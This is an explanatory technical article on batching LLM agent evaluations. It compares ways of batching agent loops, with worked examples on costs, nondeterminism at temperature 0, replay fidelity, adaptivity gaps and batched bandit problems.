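# Can batched simulations stand in for multi-step LLM agents in evaluation studies?

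## Agent loops and five ways of batching them

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as searching a database, running code or writing to a customer, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Some researchers measure how well agents do a job, while others cast them as buyers, voters or players and study how they behave. Both kinds of study need many episodes, and running each one step by step is slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore use batching, which means preparing a large number of model calls in advance and sending them in bulk. Some batching methods preserve the sequence of action and response, while others break it at some point. How far the results of a batched study apply to agents that act step by step depends a good deal on where the sequence is broken.

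### The agent loop

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) describes the agent loop. On each turn, the software around the model sends it one request containing the task, descriptions of the available tools and the complete history of the run. The model returns either a tool call or a final answer. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the history and sends everything again. A live run is an episode in which this loop runs from start to finish in an environment that responds. The model observes only what the request contains, and it alone determines how many turns the run takes.

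For example, a shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle has stopped working and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order in the database and finds that the kettle cost £40 and was delivered 41 days ago. It then fetches the shop's refund rules, which allow 30 days for a change of mind and 90 days for faulty goods, and pays the refund. If the kettle had been delivered 120 days ago, the agent should have refused at the last step. An agent that never fetched the rules might have refused even at 41 days, guessing that 30 days is the usual limit.

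The example is a simplified version of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which an agent uses tools, follows a shop's written guidelines and talks to a customer played by a second language model. *τ-bench* grades the agent by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also separates the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has paid, but the outcome is whether the payment exists in the shop's records.

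The notation is standard, and *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has a compact version of it. An observation $o_t$ is what the agent receives: first the task prompt $o_0$, later the result of each action. An action $a_t$ is what the model puts out in reply. The history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)$ is everything up to the moment of choice, and the trajectory $\tau = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_T, a_T)$ is the full record of the episode. The policy $\pi$, as *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, maps a history to a probability distribution over actions. In practice the policy is a model together with its prompt and settings, so a new system prompt makes a new policy even if the model stays the same. (Yao and colleagues use "policy" for the shop's written guidelines; "rules" will do for those here.)

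The probability of a trajectory is then a product:

$$p(\tau) = P(o_0)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P_{\text{env}}(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The $\pi$ factors are the policy terms and the $P_{\text{env}}$ factors are the environment terms. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, write the same product one level down, with a separate policy term for every token the model generates. For the kettle, $T = 2$:

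$$p(\tau) = P(o_0)\,\pi(a_0 \mid h_0)\,P_{\text{env}}(o_1 \mid h_0, a_0)\,\pi(a_1 \mid h_1)\,P_{\text{env}}(o_2 \mid h_1, a_1)\,\pi(a_2 \mid h_2)$$

Suppose the customer's message is given, so $P(o_0) = 1$, and the model looks up the order first with probability 0.9, then fetches the rules with probability 0.8, then pays with probability 0.95. The database and the rules file can each return only one result, so the environment terms equal 1, and this trajectory has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. The model can also reach the goal by skipping the rules after the lookup (probability 0.2) and then paying (probability 0.5), which adds 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09. Task success, the share of live runs that reach the goal, is the sum of the probabilities of all such trajectories.

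Environment terms do not always equal 1. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes the τ-bench tasks as having database tools that respond deterministically, but a simulated customer whose replies are random draws and who may disclose the relevant facts gradually. An agent that asks the customer what went wrong with the kettle could get a different answer on each run.

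Swapping one model for another changes the policy terms but not the form of the environment terms, which do not depend on the model's parameters. But every later term depends on the history, which includes the earlier actions, so a different choice at $a_0$ changes the situation in which the model chooses $a_1$ and $a_2$. Mistakes in an agent's run can therefore propagate and compound, as Anthropic notes.

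### Why researchers batch

Live runs are expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that running one agent through eight benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in model fees, and that the 242 runs it draws on cost about $46,000 in total. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, at several hundred dollars, and a pass over its multimodal version at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) left out one pairing of model and benchmark because it was expected to cost about $20,000.

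Most of the tokens in such a run are history that the software resends every turn. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), a test of shopping agents, the agent read about 411,000 tokens per trial on average and wrote about 5,700. If each turn adds $c$ tokens to the history, a run of $T$ turns sends $c + 2c + \ldots + Tc = cT(T+1)/2$ tokens. The total is $55c$ for ten turns and $210c$ for twenty, so doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the input.

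Model providers offer batch services, which accept a file of requests, process it when capacity allows and return the answers together. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can run evaluations through these services. According to UK AISI's *Batch Mode*, they usually charge about half the normal price and have higher rate limits, but the wait is typically under an hour and can reach 24 hours. OpenAI's *Batch API*, Anthropic's *Batch processing* and Google's *Batch API* all list the 50% discount, while SpaceXAI's *Pricing* lists 20% off for four Grok models and no discount for the others, including Grok 4.7.

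Caching can make the real saving from batching an agent smaller than the advertised discount. Providers charge less for input that repeats the beginning of a recent request, as an agent loop constantly does. At Anthropic the cache and batch discounts can be combined, but cache hits in a batch are not guaranteed, and typical rates range from 30% to 98% depending on traffic. Google Cloud's *Batch inference with Gemini* lists a 90% discount on cached tokens, which replaces the batch discount instead of adding to it. If nine tenths of a loop's input comes from the cache at that discount, the input costs 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19 of the full price when run live. Batched with the same cache hits, it costs 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, a saving of about a quarter. If the batch missed the cache entirely, it would cost 0.5, more than twice the live price.

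Waiting is the other difficulty. Batch services suit work where "you have your data ready upfront" (Loher and Dharmadhikari, 2025, *Batch Mode in the Gemini API*), but an agent can't make its second request until the first has returned and a tool has run. Inspect queues requests and, by default, sends a batch once it has 100 requests or 15 seconds have passed. It then checks for results and returns each one to the episode that requested it, and the episode's next request joins a new queue. UK AISI warns that agentic tasks can take many hours or days this way, because of the number of batches and because requests depend on earlier ones. The kettle case needs three calls in series, which would take up to three hours if each batch returns within an hour, and three days if each takes the full 24 hours.

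Anthropic's server-side tools, such as web search and code execution, are a partial exception because they run inside a batched request. A loop that uses only those tools can run several iterations before the result comes back. A tool on the researcher's own machine still needs a new request for every call.

Rate limits, the caps providers place on an account's traffic, are themselves a reason to batch. OpenAI counts batch requests against a separate, much larger limit and accepts up to 50,000 of them in one batch. For a researcher who wants 50,000 decisions, batching may be the only practical way to get them in a day.

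Batching also gives experimental control, which would be a reason to use it even if live runs were free. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a model before and after training by holding recorded histories fixed and scoring each action under both versions. In live runs, the two versions would soon face different situations, so a difference in their actions could come from the model or the situation. Live environments can also add variation of their own, which makes results harder to reproduce. The social-deduction game in *Lies We Can See* (2026) runs on a Minecraft server whose clock keeps moving while the agents' programs execute. An optional mode pauses the server, which gives strict determinism but lowers throughput.

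### The refund agent in five forms

A batched study is any experiment that sends many model calls in bulk, either instead of running agents one step at a time or as part of doing so. It is a batched approximation if it cuts at least one link of the agent loop. Suppose the shop wants to test its agent on 1,000 refund requests.

**Lockstep batching** advances all 1,000 episodes together. One bulk request collects the first action for every episode. The software then runs each tool call against that episode's own copy of the database, adds the result to that episode's history, and sends the next bulk request. Finished episodes drop out. The method relies on a difference between models and simulators described in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026). A model keeps nothing between calls, so one copy can serve every episode, but each episode needs its own simulator. Singh,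 Torres and colleagues (2026) used lockstep batching in *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction* to test a model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes, pooling all active episodes into waves.

**Fixed phases** replace the loop with preset stages. In the planning phase, the model lists the checks it would make for each case. Code then fetches the order and the rules for all 1,000 cases, regardless of the plans. In the acting phase, the model uses this material to make a decision, and in the judging phase, another call grades that decision against the rules. Singh and colleagues built a similar design for comparison, in which three specialist models choose chapters, subsections and final codes in a set order with no shared context. It takes three model calls per note, compared with about 12 to 14 turns for the looping version.

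**Replayed steps** use existing trajectories, such as the logs of a human clerk or an older agent. The researcher cuts each log before every decision, shows the tested model the history up to that point and asks for one action. The three decisions in the kettle case can all go into the same batch because their histories already exist. The tested model's answer doesn't change later requests, so even if it chooses to skip the rules, the next request includes them. Continuing live from the middle of a log would take more work because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the researcher must first restore the environment to its state at that moment.

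A close variant asks for no new action and computes how probable the recorded ones are. For two policies $A$ and $B$ on the same trajectory, the environment terms cancel:

$$\log\frac{p_A(\tau)}{p_B(\tau)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_A(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_B(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

The comparison therefore needs no environment. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* uses a ratio of this kind to measure which version of the model is more likely to produce a complete recorded run. It counts the model's reasoning as part of its response.

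In a **single-call episode**, one prompt describes the shop, the tools and the customer, and the model writes the whole exchange or just states what the agent would do. The model doesn't query a database, so it makes up any delivery date it mentions.

**Round-based updating** applies when several agents share a state. Suppose three refund agents draw on a £100 fund. In each round, all three read the same balance and decide what to pay before the software subtracts any payments, so the second agent does not see that the first has just spent £60. *Lies We Can See* uses this structure. At the start of each step, every living agent chooses an action, and the software dispatches the actions together.

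The table marks each term of the product as kept, fixed in advance, or replaced. A term is kept if the tested model or the real environment still generates it, fixed in advance if code or a recording determines it before the model answers, and replaced if something else generates it.

| Form | Looking up the order and the rules: $\pi(a_0 \mid h_0)$, $\pi(a_1 \mid h_1)$ | Paying or refusing: $\pi(a_2 \mid h_2)$ | Responses: $P_{\text{env}}(o_1 \mid h_0, a_0)$, $P_{\text{env}}(o_2 \mid h_1, a_1)$ |
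|---|---|---|---|
| Lockstep batching | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Fixed phases | Fixed in advance by code | Kept, on a history that code assembles | Kept, for queries that code chooses |
| Replayed steps | Kept, each on a recorded history | Kept, on a recorded history | Fixed in advance by the recording |
| Single-call episode | Replaced by part of one long text | Replaced by part of the same text | Replaced by the model's invention |
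| Round-based updating | Kept, on the shared state at the start of the round | Kept, on the shared state at the start of the round | Replaced by one joint update for all agents |

By this count, a study that uses lockstep batching is batched but is not a batched approximation. Real studies also combine these forms, for example by running fixed phases within each round of a multi-agent simulation.

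### Five kinds of claim

Whether a cut matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. Task success under policy $\pi$, denoted $S(\pi)$, is the total probability of all trajectories that reach the goal.

A claim about a **level** gives $S(\pi)$ a value, such as "the agent settles 40% of refund requests correctly." The researcher has to say which success rate they mean. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of single trials succeeds in all of three trials only about 42% of the time, and a shop may care more about the three-trial rate.

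A **ranking** orders policies, as in $S(\pi_A) > S(\pi_B)$, but does not show how good either one is. A test that took ten points off every agent's score would get all the levels wrong but still rank the agents correctly. *EarlyEval*, which cuts costs by predicting a run's outcome before it finishes, therefore checks individual agents' success rates and their leaderboard order separately.

The **effect of a treatment** is the difference $S(\pi') - S(\pi)$ between two policies that differ in one respect the researcher chose. The shop might add a line to the prompt asking for leniency to long-standing customers and find that refunds rise by eight points (the measured quantity need not be success). In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) make claims of this kind about simulated people. They vary whether the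 prompt explains the experiment, guides the model's reasoning, or does both, and measure how much closer each version brings the model's choices to human ones.

An **existence** claim is that an agent sometimes shows a behaviour, without specifying how often. One trajectory showing the behaviour is enough to support it. Anthropic gives an example from the successor to τ-bench, in which Claude Opus 4.5 was working on a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's rules. The loophole served the customer better than the expected answer, but the model failed the test as written.

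The remaining kind of claim describes how behaviour **develops over time**. For example, the refund agent might refuse at first and give way after the customer's third appeal, or it might misread the delivery date early on and defend the error for the rest of the conversation. Such a claim is about how $a_t$ depends on the agent's own earlier actions and the responses to them, so it involves the order of events within a trajectory, which a success rate leaves out.

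## Batched runs that keep the loop intact

Lockstep batching keeps every link of the agent loop, so advancing 1,000 refund episodes together should give every possible trajectory the same probability as running them separately. This holds provided that the software builds each request from that episode's own history, the episodes share no state, and neither the environment nor the agent depends on the clock.

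### Why the order of the calls does not matter

Number the episodes $i = 1, \ldots, N$ and add the number to each symbol, so that $a_t^i$ is the action in episode $i$ at step $t$. If the customers' opening messages are given, and the environment term counts as 1 after an episode's last action, the probability of everything that happens is

$$\prod_{t}\prod_{i}\pi(a_t^i \mid h_t^i)\,P_{\text{env}}(o_{t+1}^i \mid h_t^i, a_t^i) \;=\; \prod_{i}\prod_{t}\pi(a_t^i \mid h_t^i)\,P_{\text{env}}(o_{t+1}^i \mid h_t^i, a_t^i) \;=\; \prod_{i}p(\tau^i)$$

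The left side multiplies the probabilities step by step, as in lockstep batching, and the right side multiplies them episode by episode, as in separate live runs. The factors are the same, so the order doesn't change the product. If two kettle episodes each follow the path with probability 0.684, the probability that both do is 0.684 × 0.684 ≈ 0.468 in either design.

The first two conditions allow each factor to contain only its own episode's history. If two episodes used one database, a payment in the first could change what the second reads, and the product would no longer split into one part per episode. If a tool's output depends on the clock, the product still splits, but the environment term becomes $P_{\text{env}}(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, w)$, where $w$ is the time when the tool runs. Lockstep batching can move $w$ by hours.

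### One step, from queue to history

A step begins when the software queues the next request of every episode. The first condition fails at this point if the researcher puts several episodes into one prompt to save money. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs for Political Science Text* (Hilbig 2026) distinguishes this practice, prompt batching, from a provider's batch service, which keeps each item in its own request. When Hilbig put ten texts into each prompt, the average scores of five local models barely changed, but some pairings of model and task failed. For example, GPT-5.5 returned unusable output for 68% of the items in one task. In an agent study, prompt batching would also let the model read one customer's case while deciding another's.

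The software then submits the batch, but the batch service may not accept every setting the live agent uses. According to UK AISI, Google's batch mode currently supports neither web search nor thinking (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). An agent that thinks when live but not in a batch has a different policy in the two designs, so the $\pi$ terms no longer match.

The results then return, usually all at once, so one slow request can delay every episode. Some requests fail, and the failure rate may depend on the time of day. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 100 live runs in which Claude tried to break into a test system. Anthropic's servers returned an overload error for 91 of the 1,135 calls, the software did not retry them, and 39 runs ended there. The results therefore depended partly on how busy the servers were during one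 seven-hour window. A batched version would have run under different server conditions, and a researcher who compared the two without retrying failed calls could mistake the effect of server load for an effect of batching.

Most clock problems arise when the software executes the tool calls, because the gap between two actions grows from seconds to hours. A login that lasts 30 minutes will expire before the agent's second lookup. Websites also change in the meantime. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) describes a news service that returned different headlines when queried again for the same period, because it lists the most recent articles in the period and its collection keeps growing. Timeouts can also let one episode affect another, even if the two share no data. If 1,000 tool calls start at once on one machine,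 they compete for its processors, and a command that finishes within a 60-second limit in a live run may time out.

The delay between batches can change the outcome even for the refund agent. Suppose a customer changes their mind about a kettle and asks for a refund on day 30, the last day the rules allow. In a live run, the agent looks up the purchase seconds later, sees that it is 30 days old, and pays. If the first batch takes 24 hours, the lookup returns 31 days and the agent refuses. Both decisions are correct, but the batched run has tested a different case from the live run.

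Finally, the software appends each result to its episode's history. If it also adds the current time, the model may act differently when it reads that a day has passed. The model behind a name can also change overnight. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 prompts five times a day, on two consecutive days, to seven commercial models through two routes each. For thirteen of the fourteen combinations of model and route, verdicts on the documents varied no more between days than within a day. The exception was gemini-3.8-flash through one of its routes, which gave the same verdicts all day and then different ones on two prompts the next day, under an unchanged model name.

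A simulated environment can avoid most of these failures. The researcher gives each episode its own database and random-number generator, stops the simulated clock while the model is answering, and serves saved copies of web pages. This is often impossible with live websites and real accounts, and in those cases lockstep batching through a slow service is a poor substitute for separate runs.

### Why temperature 0 does not fix the output

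Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, but the same prompt often still produces different text, partly because of how the server groups requests.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model's score for each candidate token is the result of many long sums, which the processor splits into parts. Standard software chooses the split partly by how many requests it is handling together, so the scores for one prompt can differ slightly between a batch of one and a batch of fifty.

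A slight difference can change which token a model picks when two are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same question, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts diverged from that token on.

The primary work on the role of batching is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. It shows that a server gives exactly the same answers when it receives exactly the same set of requests. Answers to the same request vary because the set varies, and a user cannot control how many other requests arrive at the same moment. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor also gave results identical to the last bit, which counts against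 a common explanation that answers vary because the processor's parallel parts finish in an unpredictable order.

To measure the effect, He gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

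He's fix is to make the order of every sum independent of the batch, a property called batch invariance. This requires changes to the model's normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. For matrix multiplication, the software divides the work the same way at every batch size, which reduced its speed by about 20%. For attention, it cuts each sequence into pieces of a fixed size rather than a fixed number of pieces, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 with a later one, compared with the usual 26.

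Suzuki, who works at another company, later tested batch invariance in the serving software vLLM by sending eight requests at a time. With the feature off, a Gemma model's output varied on 58 of 70 prompts and its verdict on 5. With it on, no output varied, but the run took 18% longer. Even with the feature on, more than 100 of 776 outputs differed from the reference run when Suzuki lowered the limit on how much prompt text the server processes at once and again sent eight requests at a time.

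How often a token flips depends on the model and the prompt. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), moving a prompt from a batch of one to a batch of 50 changed the top token for 1.0% of prompts. Final scores can move more than that on small tests. Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points (fewer than three problems) on a 30-problem mathematics contest and 1 point on a set of 500 problems. With 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, the deviations fell to 0 and 0.12 points.

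This noise affects live runs as well as lockstep batches, because a live request also shares a server with other people's requests. Strictly, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is an average over the groups in which a request might be processed. The two designs remain equivalent if those groups have the same average effect on the model's choices in both. They would differ if, for example, a provider's batch service used much larger groups and group size favoured certain answers, but there is no good evidence for or against that. The noise does rule out a token-by-token match between a batched run and a live one. One flipped token can change a tool call and with it the rest of the episode, so experimenters who fork a run also need a control fork with the same model.

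### Batch and ordinary endpoints

Apart from rounding differences, a researcher who uses a provider's batch endpoint, the address that accepts bulk requests, assumes that it serves the same model in the same way as the ordinary endpoint. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of the two, so the direct evidence consists of user complaints. On a Google forum, asifimran reported in *Performance degradation when using Batch prediction* that Gemini located objects in images much less accurately through the batch service. Another user in the thread got batch answers in the wrong format, but that user's code writes the settings differently for the two endpoints, so the settings may never have taken effect. On OpenAI's forum, a user reported in *Why are requests in batches so much less effective than single API* that 10% to 70% of batched requests failed, though nearly all of the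 same requests succeeded as single calls. In *Batch processing gets different results than individual requests*, a user reports that the model randomly said in batched replies that it could not analyse images, which is what one would expect if some of the images never reached it.

These posts concern older models and contain no controls, and users whose batches worked had little reason to post. Hilbig had better results with GPT-5.5, which completed 7,605 requests through OpenAI's batch service without an error or unreadable answer. This is evidence against a general breakdown, but Hilbig did not compare the accuracy of the answers with that of ordinary calls.

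Comparisons between other routes to the same model show that a difference is at least plausible. Suzuki tested seven models and found a difference in one, Claude Haiku 4.5. With the same version and settings, its output varied on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service and on 2 through Amazon's. Suzuki measured consistency but not correctness. In *Token Arena* (2026), 19 endpoints serving the open model gpt-oss-120B differed by up to 4.8 points in quality score and by up to 9.5 points on one mathematics contest. However, different hosts may compress the model differently, so these results provide little evidence about two endpoints run by one provider.

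This uncertainty matters most when the endpoint changes together with the treatment. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) includes an exploratory experiment in which GPT-5 either read all the image patches of a tissue slide in one ordinary request or judged each patch separately through the batch service. Any difference between the endpoints would have looked like an effect of the reading method. The later experiment on the full dataset used the batch service throughout, which removes the problem. Researchers can also test for a difference directly. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends sending fixed prompts repeatedly to both endpoints and comparing the two sets of answers with a statistical test.

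### What counts as the same run

The model is not the only source of variation. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested whether the environment alone could repeat a run. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps for messages, music and payments. They took all 71 failures from 147 old runs by a GPT-4o agent and executed the recorded code again, unchanged and with no model calls.

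They replayed each run under two settings. The first used the declared settings, with the random-number generator seeded once at the start. The second reset the seed before every interaction. A run counted as reproduced if its printed output, its database changes and its test results all matched the record, in two separate attempts. By that standard the declared settings reproduced 42 runs and resetting the seed reproduced 68. Most of the difference disappeared when Liu and Lu compared less:

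| What must match the record | Declared settings | Seed reset each time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 | 26 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 | 4 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 | 0 |

The missing run in the last two rows was too slow to finish within the time limit.

Login tokens explain most of the gap. AppWorld draws each token's expiry time at random, so a second login can print different text even if nothing else has changed. Of the 30 runs with at least two login requests, the declared settings reproduced one and resetting the seed reproduced 27. All 41 runs with fewer logins passed under both. In the four runs that still differed in the second row, the phone app's records differed, including password-reset codes, but the verdict was the same. All the runs come from one agent and one old version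 of AppWorld. A check of twelve runs on a second benchmark found no discrepancies.

Whether two runs are "the same" therefore depends on what a researcher needs to match. For a claim about success rates, matching verdicts are enough. For a claim that an agent made a forbidden payment, the database must match. For a claim about how behaviour develops, the text must match too, because a live model reads it and can react to a new expiry time, which recorded code cannot do. The equivalence between lockstep and live runs is weaker than any of these matches, since it only requires outputs to come from the same distribution, and the expiry time can vary within that distribution. Repeated runs can differ in most details and still agree on average. In the study that found the changing headlines, two runs of a GPT model differed on 43% of the titles of its financial scenarios, yet their pooled estimates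 of how much the scenarios multiplied portfolio risk agreed to within 0.006.

Continuing a run from a reproduced state is a stricter test than any check in the table. Liu and Lu took one run with 20 logins that had passed every check under both settings, and added the same few lines of code to each version. The logins had produced 20 different tokens under the declared settings, and the same token 20 times with the seed reset. The added code logged out and then tried to use the first token again. Under the declared settings the token still worked and the code created a playlist, but with the seed reset, logging out had cancelled the only token and the music app refused the request.

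## Fixed phases: what is lost when an agent cannot change its plan

In the fixed-phase version of the refund study, code fetches the order and the rules, and the model can't ask for anything else. This loses nothing in the kettle case, because the agent needs the rules whatever the order record contains. But suppose the kettle came in a bundle, and the record contains only the number of a second order that holds the delivery date. A live agent can look up the second order, but in the fixed design the fetching is already over.

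### Open-loop and closed-loop choice

An open-loop agent chooses all its actions from the first observation. In the notation of *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, its policy is $\pi(a_t \mid o_0)$. A closed-loop agent, with policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, chooses each action from the whole history. Most fixed-phase designs fall in between. The agent chooses the actions within a phase without seeing their results, but it can use the results of earlier phases. A design with a single phase is fully open-loop, and a design with one action per phase, each chosen by the model, is the ordinary agent loop.

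Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, proposed a measure of what an agent gives up by choosing in advance. For a problem instance $I$, let $\text{ADAPT}(I)$ be the best expected result of any policy that may use earlier observations, and $\text{NONADAPT}(I)$ the best expected result of any policy that fixes its choices beforehand. The adaptivity gap of a class of problems is the largest ratio between the two:

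$$\sup_I \frac{\text{ADAPT}(I)}{\text{NONADAPT}(I)}$$

The ratio is never below 1, because a closed-loop policy can ignore its observations. Both quantities describe the best possible policy, so the gap is a property of the problem. A particular model may gain all, some or none of the available advantage.

### When an observation changes the best action

Suppose an agent is looking for an answer in a folder of 21 files: a start file, ten index files and ten data files. The start file contains the name of one index file, picked at random. Each index file contains the name of one data file, also picked at random. The answer is in the data file reached by following these names from the start file. The agent knows all the file names, will recognise the answer when it sees it, and may read three files. If it chooses each file after reading the previous one, it reads the start file, then the index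 file named there, then the data file named in that index file, and always succeeds.

If the agent has to request all three files in one phase, it does best by ignoring the chain and requesting three data files, which succeeds 30% of the time. Splitting the three reads over two phases doesn't help. If the agent reads only the start file in the first phase, it learns which index file to read, but reading that file in the second phase leaves no phase for reading the data file it identifies. Guessing two data files in the second phase is better and succeeds 20% of the time. If the agent instead reads the start file and a guessed index file together, the guess is right 10% of the time, and otherwise the agent has one read left to guess a data file, so it succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. No other split beats 30%.

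Choosing each read in turn works about 3.3 times as well (1/0.3) as choosing them all in advance. With 100 index files and 100 data files, the ratio would be about 33, and it keeps growing with the number of files, so the adaptivity gap has no upper limit for chains of this kind. The agent could still be certain of getting the right data file if it used extra reads to request all ten at once. When lookups use few resources and the list of possible targets is short, a fixed-phase study can likewise fetch everything the agent might need.

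In a different kind of search, an agent that fixes its plan in advance needs no extra tests. Suppose one of eight software modules is faulty, and a test can report whether the fault lies in any chosen subset. An agent that chooses each test after seeing the last result can halve the candidates each time, from eight to four to two to one, so it needs three tests. An agent that must choose all its tests in advance can also manage with three. It numbers the modules from 0 to 7 in binary, from 000 to 111, then tests those whose first digit is 1 (4, 5, 6 and 7), those whose second digit is 1 (2, 3, 6 and 7) and those whose third digit is 1 (1, 3, 5 and 7). The results yes, no, yes give 101, which is module 5. No method can guarantee the answer with fewer than three tests, because two yes-or-no results have only four combinations.

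The agent learns just as much from each test as it would by choosing in turn. The difference from the file search is that the second test is equally good after either result of the first: modules 2, 3, 6 and 7 contain half of the upper four and half of the lower four. To put this generally, let $Q(o, a)$ be the best success rate still within reach if the agent observes $o$, takes action $a$ and then continues as well as possible. The loss from choosing $a$ before seeing $o$ is

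$$\mathbb{E}_o\!\left[\max_a Q(o,a)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_o\!\left[Q(o,a)\right] \;\geq\; 0$$

The loss from fixing the plan is zero exactly when some single action is best after every observation that can occur. In the file search, the agent needs to read a different file next for each of the ten names in the start file, so the loss is not zero. A researcher considering fixed phases should therefore ask whether a result changes what the agent should do next. A result that only changes the final decision can wait until the end of the phase.

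### How many decision points are enough

For some problems, theorists have proved limits on the loss. In the stochastic knapsack problem of Dean and colleagues, a packer fills a container of limited capacity with items whose values are known and whose sizes are drawn independently from known distributions. The packer learns an item's size only by putting it in, can't take it out, and stops at the first item that overflows the container. That item earns nothing. The adaptivity gap here is at most 4, so the best fixed order earns, on average, at least a quarter of the best adaptive packer's average earnings.

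The loss is often far smaller than that. In one of their examples, the capacity is 1 and each of three items is worth 1. Item 1 has size 0.2 or 0.6, item 2 always has size 0.8, and item 3 has size 0.4 or 0.9. Where an item has two possible sizes, they are equally likely. After packing item 1, an adaptive packer adds item 2 if 0.8 of the space is left and tries item 3 if only 0.4 is left. This earns 1.75 on average, compared with 1.5 for the best fixed order, a ratio of 7/6.

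Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, found instances with a ratio of about 1.37, up from 1.25, so the worst-case ratio is between 1.37 and 4. They also studied a harsher version in which an overflow forfeits everything packed so far. In that version, the worst-case ratio is between 2 and 8.47, and a single look at the remaining space can multiply the best expected value by up to 1.69. Part of their motivation is that prompts to a language model, and the tool calls they trigger, cost money and take time.

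The bound of 4 doesn't hold for packing problems in general. *Adaptivity and Approximation for Stochastic Packing Problems*, by Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, studies items with sizes in several dimensions, such as jobs that use both memory and processor time. According to a talk abstract on Microsoft's site, the gap can then grow with the square root of the number of dimensions $d$, even when each item either uses a resource or doesn't.

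A second body of theory counts how many decision points an agent needs. In a two-armed bandit problem, a decision maker chooses between two options $T$ times, and each choice brings a random reward. The regret is the expected reward lost by not choosing the better option every time. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, split the $T$ choices into $M$ batches, so that a choice can depend only on the results of earlier batches. They assumed that each option's rewards are independent draws from one unchanging distribution without heavy tails. With the best batch sizes, the worst-case regret grows as

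$$T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. For a million choices, this comes to 1,000,000 with one batch, 10,000 with two, about 2,700 with three and about 1,250 with five. A decision maker who sees every result immediately has a worst-case regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000. The number of batches needed to match that rate grows only as $\log \log T$. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of options and proved that letting the decision maker choose the batch sizes along the way hardly improves it.

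The batches have to be the right sizes. With two batches, the first should contain about 10,000 of the million choices. If one option's average reward is 0.1 higher, splitting those 10,000 choices evenly between the options loses 500 in reward and is nearly always enough to identify the better one. If the two batches were equal, the first would contain 500,000 choices, and splitting them evenly would lose 25,000. In a simulation by Perchet and colleagues with normally distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 choices, five batches of well-chosen sizes did better than a standard adaptive method that used roughly 50 batches.

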